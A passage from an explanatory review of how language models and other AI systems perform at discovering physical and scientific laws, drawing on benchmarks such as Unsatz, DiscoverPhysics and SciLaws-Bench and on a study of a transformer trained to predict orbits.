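A good model should still use background knowledge. Scientists rarely start from bare numbers, and what they already know often lets them choose between formulas that fit equally well. The four pendulum timings only weakly favoured the square root over the parabola, but anyone who knows how pendulums behave would rightly reject the parabola at once.

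Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two sources. For two competing laws A and B,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A)/P(data | B).

The first factor on the right is prior knowledge, and the second is how much better A predicts the data than B does. If the data can't separate the laws, the second factor is close to 1 and the choice should rest on prior knowledge. But suppose someone initially favours the inverse-square law by a million to one, then measures twice the force it predicts, with an error of 1 per cent. That reading is so improbable under the law that it outweighs the prior odds. GPT-4.1 mistakenly kept the remembered law after getting readings like that.

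Altered laws can also make a model look stubborn when it has good reason to doubt the data. In one hard version of the heat law, the heat approaches infinity as the change in temperature approaches zero. Zheng and colleagues themselves class such laws as major violations of physical principle. A physicist who got those readings would suspect the apparatus before doubting the known law, although a model has less reason to suspect the data because of the warning in its instructions.

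Whether recall is good enough also depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who asks how long a pendulum must be to swing once every two seconds wants the right answer, and it makes no difference whether the model remembers the formula or fits it to the data.

Recalling a correct law is a mistake when the question is what a particular set of observations shows. Suppose a laboratory measures gravity at very short distances, where the inverse-square law might fail, and asks a model what law the readings follow. If the model answers "inverse square" from memory, the laboratory will take this as new support for the law, even though the answer didn't come from the readings. The laboratory could then miss a real departure from the law.

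## Can models tell which quantities matter, which are hidden and which are irrelevant?

Models can only partly tell these apart. They almost always include a quantity in the law if it has its own column in the data, even if the column is noise. Strong models can often establish that a hidden quantity exists, but they usually get its behaviour wrong.

Most of the tests described so far could not show whether models can tell which quantities matter, because the test designers had already picked the variables. In several studies from 2026, the model makes at least part of that choice.

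### An investigation from start to finish

The most demanding of these studies is Unsatz, from November 2026. It is the source of the earlier ecology example, in which two recorded populations compete only through two unrecorded resources. Ji and colleagues generated 80 systems in 20 fields, from mechanics to spectroscopy. They used private random seeds, so no model can have seen the equations in training. Each of nine models investigated every system once. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems (60 per cent) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24, too close to rank.

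To solve one ecology system, GPT-6 Astra used more than two fifths of its budget of 243 units to measure hidden variables. A standard run took 2 units, holding a population at a fixed value took 8, and reading one hidden variable at one moment took 15. The model used 137 units on 18 experiments and 105 on seven readings of hidden variables.

The readings established that there were exactly two latent variables. The model then wrote its hypotheses in the benchmark's modelling language, in which a program gives one equation for the change in each variable and one for each recorded signal. Its equation for the first resource, r, was

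rate of change of r = A·u − (h + v·x + p·z)·r,

where u is the feed, x and z are the two populations, and A, h, v and p are constants. The feed replenishes the resource, and the resource runs down faster when either population is large.

The shared fitter then chose the constants by simulating the program under every experiment the agent had run. The agent couldn't run its own code, so its only numerical feedback on a hypothesis was the remaining misfit, or *training error*. GPT-6 Astra requested 32 fits, compared models with one and two resources as the data accumulated, and submitted one program.

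Some of the hidden test experiments started outside the range the agent could explore, some used interventions unavailable to it, and some ran ten times as long as a standard run. An agent solves a system if its average error on the worst of these groups is below a tenth of the system's variation. GPT-6 Astra passed with an error of 0.091.

The program was still partly wrong. In the simulated system only one population uses up each resource, but in GPT-6 Astra's equations both populations use up both resources. The model had found the right hidden quantities but added two links that do not exist. Testing predictions does not reveal such links if their effect is small enough.

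Ji and colleagues scored predictions because different formulas can describe the same behaviour. Of the 230 programs that passed, only 6 had the same terms as the true program, and 25 had a different number of latent variables.

Methods without a language model did far worse on systems that change over time. Nine of them, including PySR, together solved 4 of 48 such systems, while GPT-6 Astra solved 30. Two versions with added latent variables solved none.

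### Right quantities, wrong equations

Agents had enough data in most of the failed investigations. In 268 of the 490 failures, the true structure passed the tests when the fitter applied it to the experiments the agent had run. In another 180, it passed when the fitter started from the true values of the constants. The data left the constants undetermined in only the remaining 42. The proportions are nearly the same for successful investigations, so better experiments explain little of the success.

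Ji and colleagues found similar evidence when they swapped data between agents for systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved and another agent had not. GPT-6 Astra's structure passed on the other agent's data in 193 of 210 cases, while the other agent's structure passed on GPT-6 Astra's data in 11 of 197.

A structure can be wrong because it omits or misdescribes a latent variable. The nine agents carried out 162 investigations of 18 systems with latent variables. They obtained at least one reading of a latent variable in 122 investigations, and in 76 they asked for one more latent variable than existed, which revealed how many there were. The final program declared the right number in only 69, so in at least seven cases the agent had learned the number but did not use it.

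Agents were no more likely to solve the system when they declared the right number. They solved it in 8 of those 69 investigations and in 11 of the other 93, or 12 per cent of each. A wrong number is not always a serious mistake, since two hidden stores that rise and fall together can act as one.

Ji and colleagues then had four of the agents investigate the same 18 systems again, with every latent variable recorded as an extra signal. The table shows how many they solved.

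| Model | Latent variables hidden | Latent variables recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| All four (out of 72) | 8 | 17 |

The number of successes doubled, so hiding the variables does matter, but 55 of the 72 investigations still failed. The same four agents solved 45 of 60 investigations of time-varying systems that never had latent variables, excluding networks. The systems with latent variables must therefore be harder in other ways too, and seeing every quantity was often not enough for the agents to work out how the quantities act on each other.

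In one network of twelve nodes, all of them visible, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections. GPT-6 Astra modelled the nodes as nonlinear, with connections whose influence levels off, and its error was 0.094. DeepSeek modelled everything as linear, and its error was 0.97, nearly as large as the variation to be explained.

A correct account of one system can help agents solve another that shares part of its mechanism. Ji and colleagues built pairs of systems that contain the same expression, attached to different variables. Agents with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 investigations, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the second system lacked the shared expression, the program did not clearly help (2 of 42 against 1 of 64). Those success rates are too low to show whether agents wrongly applied the first system's mechanism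 to the second.

### A better fit that predicts worse

An agent guided only by training error can make its program worse by revising it. DeepSeek submitted four programs for one ecology system, and the first and last were fitted to the same eight runs. The last had a training error 76 per cent lower than the first, but its error on the hidden tests was 126, compared with 0.29 for the first.

In the first program, the equation for the second population, b, contained the term −0.054b³, which pulls the population back when it grows large. DeepSeek replaced this with a squared term whose sign depends on the feed. At the lowest feed, the new equation is

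rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b².

When b is below 0.97, the first term is larger and the population shrinks. Above 0.97, the second term is larger and the population grows faster and faster. A population that started at 2 would become infinite after about 1.5 units of time, and a standard run lasts 8. In the low-feed runs that DeepSeek ran, b never reached 0.97, so the training error did not reflect this growth. One of the hidden tests, however, started both populations near 7.3.

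A collapse on this scale is unusual. Agents replaced a passing program with a failing one in only 7 of 720 investigations. Smaller losses are common, though. Agents submitted more than one program in 510 investigations, and in 235 of these the last program predicted worse than an earlier one.

### Hidden causes in simulated worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models could find the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model releases test particles and receives noisy records of how they move. It then submits the law as a computer function, with an explanation in words. A submission passes if the function's squared error on unseen particles is below 10 per cent of the variance in their paths and if a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10 using a rubric written by experts.

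Some of these worlds contain things the agent can't see. In one, ten invisible particles pull on all the others, as dark matter is thought to do in galaxies. In another, thirty fixed particles belong to three kinds, one of which repels, and the data doesn't label which kind each one is.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 and 36 per cent, respectively. No other model passed more than two of the 22 worlds in five attempts.

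Wiemann and colleagues found that even the two strongest models consistently failed in worlds where part of the structure was hidden, such as those with dark matter, three kinds of particle or an extra dimension. Both also had more trouble than some weaker models with a plain inverse-square attraction, so hidden structure was not the only obstacle.

Missing a real cause can lead a model to invent a false one. One submission for the world with three kinds of particle did not mention that the particles differed in kind. It explained the motion by two fields that do not exist in that world, a "synthetic magnetic-like field" that turns each test particle sideways and a second field that swirls around the origin.

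In a world where particles in a ring attract one another, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, proposed a constant repulsion from the centre. After the model submitted this law, the fitter adjusted the strength of the repulsion to the data and settled on the smallest value the model had allowed, which suggests that the proposed force did not fit the data.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. They compare two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in a world where the strength of the force varies with time and regularly changes sign. In one run, the model noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured over longer periods and found the time dependence. In the other, it guessed early that the force falls as 1/r and took measurements at shorter and shorter times. The strength hardly changes over a short enough interval, so it looks constant. The model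 submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

This explanation seems to conflict with Unsatz, where most failing agents had enough data, but the two diagnoses rest on different evidence. Wiemann and colleagues examined records of the DiscoverPhysics runs, while Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the data from Unsatz. Fitting the true structure to the DiscoverPhysics data too would show whether the benchmarks disagree.

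Good predictions did not guarantee a good explanation. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept improving up to sixteen. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then refines its constants. After all sixteen rounds, the two models' average explanation scores were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.61 out of 1.

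The explanation scores also depend on how the judge reads the rubric. In one world, the force comes from a mathematical operator called a fractional Laplacian. Qwen3.5 described an inverse-square force with a strength of about 0.17, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it didn't mention the fractional operator. But in two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π, or about 0.16. Qwen3.5 may have found the right law and stated it in plainer terms, and it had no way to tell from the particles' paths which terms to use.

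### Noticing that something is odd

Agents in both benchmarks are told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* omits this information. It places an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes that the agent can push, throw or lift, and the prompt begins "Explore freely and report what you learn." In one of the 14 rooms with an altered law, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw pauses that force for ten units of time.

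Twelve models explored each room three times. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of its 42 runs (17 per cent). None of the other eleven models did so in any run.

Some agents saw the anomaly but did not investigate it. In the room with the northward force, the red ball started moving again while GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue one. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

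GPT-6 Astra also designed an experiment to distinguish between two explanations. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided, and a second collision swapped them back. The balls might be exchanging colours, or each might be flipping from one colour to the other. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. They stayed red, which fits an exchange and rules out flipping.

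It failed mostly by giving incomplete laws. The judge model accepted the evidence in 41 of its 42 reports, but only 8 gave the full law. One report, for example, established that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, named the altered law in 7 runs, but the judge found inadequate support in all its reports.

Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue about the room, raised its success rate from 17 to 29 per cent. Noticing the anomaly is therefore part of the difficulty, but most runs failed even with this help. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way.

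### The tile that does nothing

The fifteenth room is a control with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that has no effect on how they move. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room (36 per cent) for claiming that a law had been altered or for giving an unsupported explanation of ordinary motion. The total does not separate the two faults. The judge rejected all three reports by GLM-5.3 and all three by Kimi K3, but none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

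At least one model, DeepSeek-Flash, attributed an effect to the tile. It compared equal pushes on and off the tile, found that the ball travelled further on it, and concluded that the tile had lower friction. Testing the tile was reasonable, and in one of the altered rooms, where a ball lands does affect its bounce.

The comparison went wrong because the ball was already moving before each push. A push adds to the ball's existing speed, and under constant friction the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If a push adds 2 units of speed, a ball already moving at 1 unit in the same direction will go 2.25 times as far as a ball that starts from rest. The extra distance on the tile could come from a difference in starting speed.

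Unlike the request to explain a random list of numbers, the prompt in these rooms does not imply that there is a regularity to report, and the agent may say that it found nothing unusual. The rejected reports are therefore stronger evidence of invention, although three runs per model are too few to rank the models.

### Signals that carry no information

Some Unsatz systems include signals that are only noise, or that repeat a genuine signal in a delayed or altered form. The prompt includes a warning that some signals may be uninformative, but 115 of the 127 final programs for these systems predicted at least one of these noise or repeated signals.

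The scoring gave agents a reason to include signals they thought were probably useless. A program fails outright if it leaves out an informative signal, but its predictions for uninformative signals aren't scored. An agent that is 90 per cent sure a signal is useless therefore runs a one-in-ten risk of failing by leaving it out, and loses nothing directly by including it. So the 115 programs don't show that the agents thought these signals mattered.

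A model that predicts a useless signal has not always invented a mechanism for it. Grok 4.6, for example, predicted a constant value for one signal in a mechanical system, which amounts to treating the signal as patternless. Counting the programs that predict useless signals does not distinguish such an answer from an elaborate false law. Having the agent label each signal as genuine or useless, and scoring those labels separately, would be more informative.

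Including a useless signal still does indirect harm, because it uses up some of the sixteen constants a program may have. This happened to DeepSeek in the ecology system where its error rose to 126. The third signal there was a copy of the second population, delayed by two measuring intervals. Every latent variable in DeepSeek's four programs helped reproduce that delay, and none represented a resource. DeepSeek's account of the third signal was correct and supported by the data, but the signal added no information about the populations, and the programs left out the two hidden quantities that drove them.

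The agents also tended to use more constants than necessary. The true programs had between 4 and 15, with a median of 7. The agents' final programs had a median of 9, and 99 of the 692 used all 16. Of those 99, 13 per cent passed, compared with 37 per cent of the rest. Harder systems may have led agents to add constants, so this difference does not prove that the extra constants caused the failures.

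### Adding columns of random numbers

Every irrelevant column increases the chance of a coincidental pattern. With only four observations, as with the four pendulums, the correlation between the periods and a column of normally distributed random numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. On average, one such column in twenty will therefore have a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95. Five columns will usually include none that strong, but among 150 we should expect seven or eight. More observations make these coincidences much rarer.

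*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* reports a test that adds 5, 75 or 150 random columns to simulated data on tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The test compares four ways of using the language model GPT-4o, with 25 runs of each. The table gives the average squared error on held-out data.

| Method | No added columns | 5 | 75 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, constants included | 2,540 | 1,480 | 3,080 | 15,700 |
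| One guess, constants fitted | 122 | 142 | 131 | 132 |
| Repeated guesses, overall error as feedback | 63.3 | 111 | 118 | 126 |
| Repeated guesses, each term checked | 0.0141 | 0.0843 | 2.99 | 4.88 |

The last method sets each term's coefficient to zero in turn, measures how much the error on separate data rises, and keeps the six terms whose removal raises it most. Removing a term built from random numbers should barely change the error, so the method should drop it.

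With 150 added columns, this method's average error was about 350 times higher than with none, but the average is misleading. Its 95 per cent margin of error is ±9.8, twice the average, which is about what a single very bad run among 25 would produce. The added columns probably did little harm in most runs. For the method that received only the overall error, five added columns raised the error by about three quarters. That method was already inaccurate without them, so the test could show little further damage.

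None of these errors show whether a random column entered the equation. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), which tests a neural network that finds formulas, comes closer by counting how often a method recovers the correct formula. Irrelevant columns lowered that count on some of its problem sets, but the leading methods stayed in the same order.

### Adding a quantity or missing one

A model can err by including an irrelevant quantity, as when it gives the tile an effect, or by leaving out one that matters, such as a hidden resource. In the experiments with hidden causes or altered laws, omissions are much more common. Across the 14 altered rooms, the twelve models identified the changed law in only 25 of 504 runs, missing all or part of it in the other 95 per cent. The judge rejected 36 per cent of the reports on the control room. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a correct report on an altered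 room has to state the complete law, while a report on the control room only has to avoid unfounded claims.

When the data do record the quantities, however, models more often include useless ones than leave out necessary ones. In a subset of 44 Unsatz systems, agents left out a required signal in 16 of 396 investigations. Where useless signals were present, about nine in ten programs included at least one, though the scoring encouraged this.

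A program can pass a prediction test even if it omits a link between quantities or adds a false one. Among the Unsatz programs that passed with the right number of latent variables, 14 lacked a link that the true program had, 10 had an extra link, and 4 had both faults.

The two errors can also have a single cause. The invented magnetic field compensated for the three kinds of particle that the model had not found, much as the false mass term compensated for what the straight-line pendulum formula lacked. Removing the field would correct the invention but leave the motion unexplained.

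## Is a law that fits the data supported by them?

Data do not necessarily support a law that fits them. Many formulas can fit the same observations but give different answers everywhere else, a problem philosophers of science call *underdetermination*. The observations then support what the formulas have in common, but not any particular formula.

Take two formulas for the carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million, where x is the number of years since 2000:

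quadratic: 369.4 + 1.88x + 0.01375x²

exponential: 262.9 + 105.8e^(0.01702x)

| Year | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 314.7 | 314.7 |
| 1975 | 331.0 | 332.0 |
| 1992 | 355.2 | 355.2 |
| 2009 | 387.4 | 386.2 |
| 2026 | 427.6 | 427.6 |
| 2100 | 694.9 | 843.2 |

From 1958, when regular measurements of the gas began, to 2026, the two curves never differ by more than 1.3 parts per million, which natural year-to-year variation can hide. Each formula has three constants, so penalizing extra constants doesn't favor either one. In both formulas, the gas rises faster and faster. The measurements support that, but they don't support a forecast of 695 parts per million for 2100 over one of 843.

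Evidence from outside the range of the data can help choose between the two laws. For 1850, the quadratic gives 397 parts per million and the exponential gives 271. Air trapped in Antarctic ice shows that the true value was about 285, so the exponential is much closer.

More measurements can rule out particular formulas, but never all the alternatives. The pendulum timings cover three lengths, 0.25, 1.00 and 2.25 m. Suppose someone adds a term to the square-root law:

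T = 2.01√L + c(L − 0.25)(L − 1)(L − 2.25).

The new term is zero at all three lengths, so the formula fits the timings equally well for any value of c. With c = 0.1, it predicts 6.0 s for a 4.00 m pendulum instead of 4.0 s. The same construction works for any finite set of observations. Anyone who chooses the plain square root is relying on a preference for simple formulas or on knowledge of pendulums, which are both reasonable grounds but don't come from the timings.

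### Research problems with real data

SciLaws-Bench, in which Huang and colleagues ask models to separate universal constants from group parameters, also tests whether laws that fit well make scientific sense. Its 118 problems cover six disciplines and draw on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points. In the first of its two settings, 14 models receive real data and try to beat the best published formula. A model has up to 30 turns, in which it can run Python code, and then submits one formula.

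For most problems, the fit score is

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the submitted formula ÷ error of the best published formula),

with negative results counted as zero. A formula that matches the best published one on held-out data therefore scores 50 per cent, and a perfect one scores 100 per cent. If its error is at least twice the published one, it scores zero.

A separate validity score is the share of requirements from the scientific literature that the formula meets. For example, a quantity may have to stay positive or approach a known limit. A judge model runs the formula to check each requirement, and its verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts nearly as well as the experts agreed with one another.

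One problem shows underdetermination in real data. Physicists study the electric charge inside a proton by bouncing electrons off it. The formula has to predict a ratio that is close to 1 for gentle collisions and falls as the collisions get harder. Hardness is measured by x, the square of the momentum transferred. The model gets 37 readings with x between 0.007 and 1.83. The held-out readings have x between 2.07 and 5.85, and the prompt includes that range.

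GPT-5.4-mini fitted six kinds of formula. The table shows what five of them predict at the edge of the data and far beyond it. All had a typical error of about 0.012 on the 37 readings.

| Formula | At x = 1.83 | At x = 5.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + ax + bx² + cx³) | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| (1 + ax)/(1 + bx + cx² + dx³) | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| (r + (1 − r)e^(−ax))/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.848 | 0.339 |
| e^(−ax − bx²) | 0.861 | 0.526 |
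| 1 − ax/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.840 | 1.024 |

The last formula also becomes infinite near x = 2.35, just outside the data, because its denominator reaches zero there.

GPT-5.4-mini submitted the third formula. It met every validity requirement but scored only 44 per cent for fit, so it predicted worse than the best published formula. Its fit was still the third best of the 14 models. Eight models scored zero for fit, although seven of them had submitted formulas that met every requirement. Many formulas therefore met every requirement but failed badly outside the observed range.

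### When a better fit is less valid

The table gives each model's average scores as percentages. The last column comes from the second setting, where a model has to recover a hidden law.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
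| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8 | 72.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 77.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40.6 | 74.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

On average, the best models roughly matched the best published formulas. GPT-6 clearly beat GPT-5.5 only on hidden laws, where it led by 14 points. Its leads in fit and validity were about one point each, which is within the margin of error.

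Huang and colleagues then compared the models two at a time on each problem. The formula with the better fit was also the more valid one in 53.6 per cent of 9,279 pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no connection. The figure rose to 66.4 per cent for pairs whose fit scores were at least 40 points apart.

The 53.6 per cent probably understates the connection between fit and validity. When two formulas were equally valid, the comparison counted as half an agreement, which pulls the result towards 50 per cent. Such ties are likely to be common, because many formulas met all the requirements for their problem. Still, a small advantage in fit is a poor reason to think a formula is more valid.

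In one case the best-fitting formula contained an invented feature. Gold nuclei capture neutrons most strongly at particular energies, called resonances, which appear as peaks in the data. Qwen3.7-Max scored 73 per cent for fit on this problem, more than any other model, but its formula had a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. The formula met two of the five requirements.

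A resonance term adds a peak with a long slope on either side. The slopes may have improved the predictions at other energies, much as the false mass term improved the straight-line formula for the pendulums. Real gold has several resonances at tens of electronvolts, so the model may also have been drawing on memory. Either way, these data did not support the peak.

Qwen's formula also failed the check for lookup tables and other hidden numbers, so its validity score was zero. The same check rejects formulas with too many fitted constants (more than eight for the proton data). Kimi K3 failed it on 6.8 per cent of problems and GPT-6 on one problem (0.8 per cent).

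The check does not catch an unsupported term within the limit. Only a requirement for the particular problem that happens to exclude the term can catch it.

### Testing on unseen groups

One of the 52 problems with several groups concerns how crystals bend light. The model gets data on 11 materials, and Huang and colleagues withhold three others, including cadmium selenide and titanium dioxide. For each withheld material, the evaluator keeps the model's values for the universal constants, fits the group parameters to some of the readings, and scores the predictions on the rest.

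Testing on held-out groups exposes a model that treats a group parameter as a universal constant, but the opposite mistake is harder to detect. If a model treats a universal constant as a group parameter, fitting will find nearly the right value in every group, and the predictions will be almost as accurate, so the held-out groups won't expose it. Limiting the number of group parameters discourages this mistake.

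The limits can also do part of the sorting for the model. One problem concerns the amount of carbon dioxide, n, that a solid material holds on its surface at pressure P. The instructions allowed up to three group parameters and no universal constants, so the model only had to find the shape of the law. GPT-5.5 compared several known shapes on 799 readings in 42 groups. The average error was 0.348 for Freundlich's formula, 0.259 for Langmuir's and 0.114 for Tóth's, which is

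n = n_s·bP/(1 + (bP)^t)^(1/t).

Here n_s, b and t are group parameters. When t = 1, the formula is Langmuir's, so t measures how far a group departs from Langmuir's formula. GPT-5.5 submitted Tóth's formula and scored 53 per cent on the unseen groups, slightly better than the best published formula.

All 14 models scored 2 to 28 points lower on validity for problems with several groups than for the others, but five of them fitted the problems with several groups better. The extra difficulty therefore lay more in writing a valid law than in predicting the readings.

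### Recovering a hidden law

With real data, nobody can be certain of the true law. In the second setting, Huang and colleagues therefore replace the data with a simulator that follows a hidden law. Each hidden law is a new variant of a published formula. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake can gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. The simulator adds noise based on the real measurements, but less of it where it would otherwise obscure the law.

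A model starts with no observations and chooses which ones to make in up to ten rounds. It scores 50 per cent if it recovers the published part of the law and 75 per cent if it also finds most of the new terms. It scores 100 per cent only if it recovers the complete structure, with constants that have the right sign and roughly the right size.

GPT-5.5 submitted the quadratic for carbon dioxide in this setting, with more decimal places. The hidden law was an exponential. The model had fitted both an exponential and the quadratic before it chose, and it may have chosen wrongly because the two curves were close. The judge gave the answer 25 per cent because it captured the trend but not the structure.

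On the real carbon dioxide data, the same model scored 78 per cent for fit with a cubic curve and three repeating yearly cycles. The crystal results were the reverse, as it scored 21 per cent for fit on the real data but recovered the complete hidden law. Across all the problems, the correlation between GPT-6's fit on the real data and its score on the hidden law was only 0.06. So beating a published formula on a problem hardly predicts whether a model can find the structure behind similar data.

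### What the models already remembered

Models could have recalled the published part of a hidden law, so Huang and colleagues measured how much the models remembered. They described the inputs and the quantity to predict to each model, gave it no data, and asked it for the standard formula five times. They counted a model as remembering the formula if at least three of its five answers had the same structure as the best published formula.

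Every model recalled the formula for 11 of the 118 problems, only some did for 61, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, at 15.3 per cent. The problems are much less familiar than textbook physics. Ten OpenAI models given the same test on the Feynman equations recalled 58.8 per cent of those, compared with 28.3 per cent of the SciLaws-Bench formulas.

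The next table compares what the models found in the second setting.

| Problems | Published part recovered | Complete hidden law recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All models remember the formula | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model remembers the formula | 61% | 12–13% |

The Beer–Lambert problem is an example of the first kind. In the basic form of the Beer–Lambert law, a solution's absorbance, a measure of how much light it absorbs, is proportional to the concentration of the dissolved substance and the distance the light travels through the solution. All 14 models remembered this published form without data and recovered it in the simulated version, but none found the complete hidden law, so they succeeded only with the part they could have known in advance.

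The 61 per cent is more encouraging, because on those problems no model could reliably write down the published form from the description alone. The observations must usually have helped, though they may have done so either by allowing a model to infer the formula or by helping it recall one it had partly memorized. The drop from 92 to 61 per cent is also hard to attribute to memory alone, because well-known laws tend to be simpler and so easier to infer.

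Models recovered complete laws at nearly the same rate whether or not they remembered the published form, so remembering it did not noticeably help them find the new terms. The rate varied much more between models. GPT-6 recovered 42 per cent of the complete laws, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none. GPT-6 also recovered 39 per cent of the complete laws based on formulas that no model remembered.

Familiar formulas were also harder to improve on with real data. On average, models beat the best published formula in 12 per cent of cases when all of them recalled it and in 36 per cent when none did. Recalling a formula could keep a model from finding a better one, but some familiar formulas leave little room for improvement. For example, GPT-5.5 recalled the formula for the strength of gravity at different latitudes and tied with the published result. No model recalled the formula in a problem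 on the efficiency of cooling machines, and GPT-5.5 devised a new one and scored 81 per cent.

### Better laws than the ones submitted

A model that tries many formulas must also choose which one to submit. Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas each model had tried on the 66 real-data problems without groups, and scored them on the held-out data. Weaker models had often tried formulas about as good as the leading models' best, but submitted something worse. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 14 points higher for fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 3 or 4 points.

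Part of any such gap comes from hindsight. Among many formulas that fit the available data equally well, one will do best on the held-out data by luck, and the model couldn't have known which. The five proton formulas show how difficult the choice can be. In Unsatz too, some agents replaced good programs with bad ones because the bad ones had lower training error. But hindsight doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller for the stronger models, unless they tried fewer formulas or more similar ones.

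Running the model several times and asking it to pick the best answer did not help much. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt all 118 problems 20 times each and then choose among its own answers without seeing the held-out data. When the pool grew from 5 answers to 20, the best score in the pool rose by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the scores of the answers the model chose rose by less than 2 points.

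In 60 per cent of its choices among five answers, the model passed over an answer that scored at least as well as its pick on both fit and validity, and better on one of them. A trade-off between fit and validity can't explain those choices. Random picks would also miss such answers fairly often, so comparing the model's rate with the rate for random picks would show how much its judgement adds.

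### A network that predicts orbits

Every law so far was a formula that a model wrote down, but a model can also predict well without stating one. Researchers then have to work out what law, if any, its predictions follow. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force.

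They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Given only positions and the time between them, it learned to predict the next positions. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

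Vafa and colleagues then gave the network some correct values of the gravitational force and trained it further to predict the rest. It predicted them poorly, although a network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples. PySR searched for a formula linking the predicted forces to the masses and the distance, and returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance.

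Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But PySR always returns some formula, so five unrelated formulas could instead mean that the predicted forces follow no simple law.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This shows that the method can work, but the comparison model had information the network lacked. A planet's mass has no effect on its path in these simulations, so the network could not infer the mass from the positions. They partly made up for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the extra training, which is enough to set that system's scale.

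They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal both masses. PySR still found a wrong law, in which force is proportional to m₁e^(−r). So missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure.

The network may have learned only as much as its task required. Vafa and colleagues found evidence for this in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they had such a network reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board. Predicting a legal move doesn't require reconstructing the full board, just as predicting a planet's next position doesn't require computing a force.

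### The same test on language models

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most predictions were poor, and PySR did not recover Newton's law from them.

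These models had certainly learned Newton's law, and the prompt that Vafa and colleagues print contains enough data to apply it. At one position the outcome is 0.0000291 and the squared distance from the sun is 728, so their product is 0.0212. If the outcome follows an inverse-square law, this product is the same everywhere along the orbit. At the last position the squared distance is 657, so the predicted outcome is 0.0212/657, or 0.0000323. Computing the product for the other known outcomes would confirm or refute the inverse-square guess.

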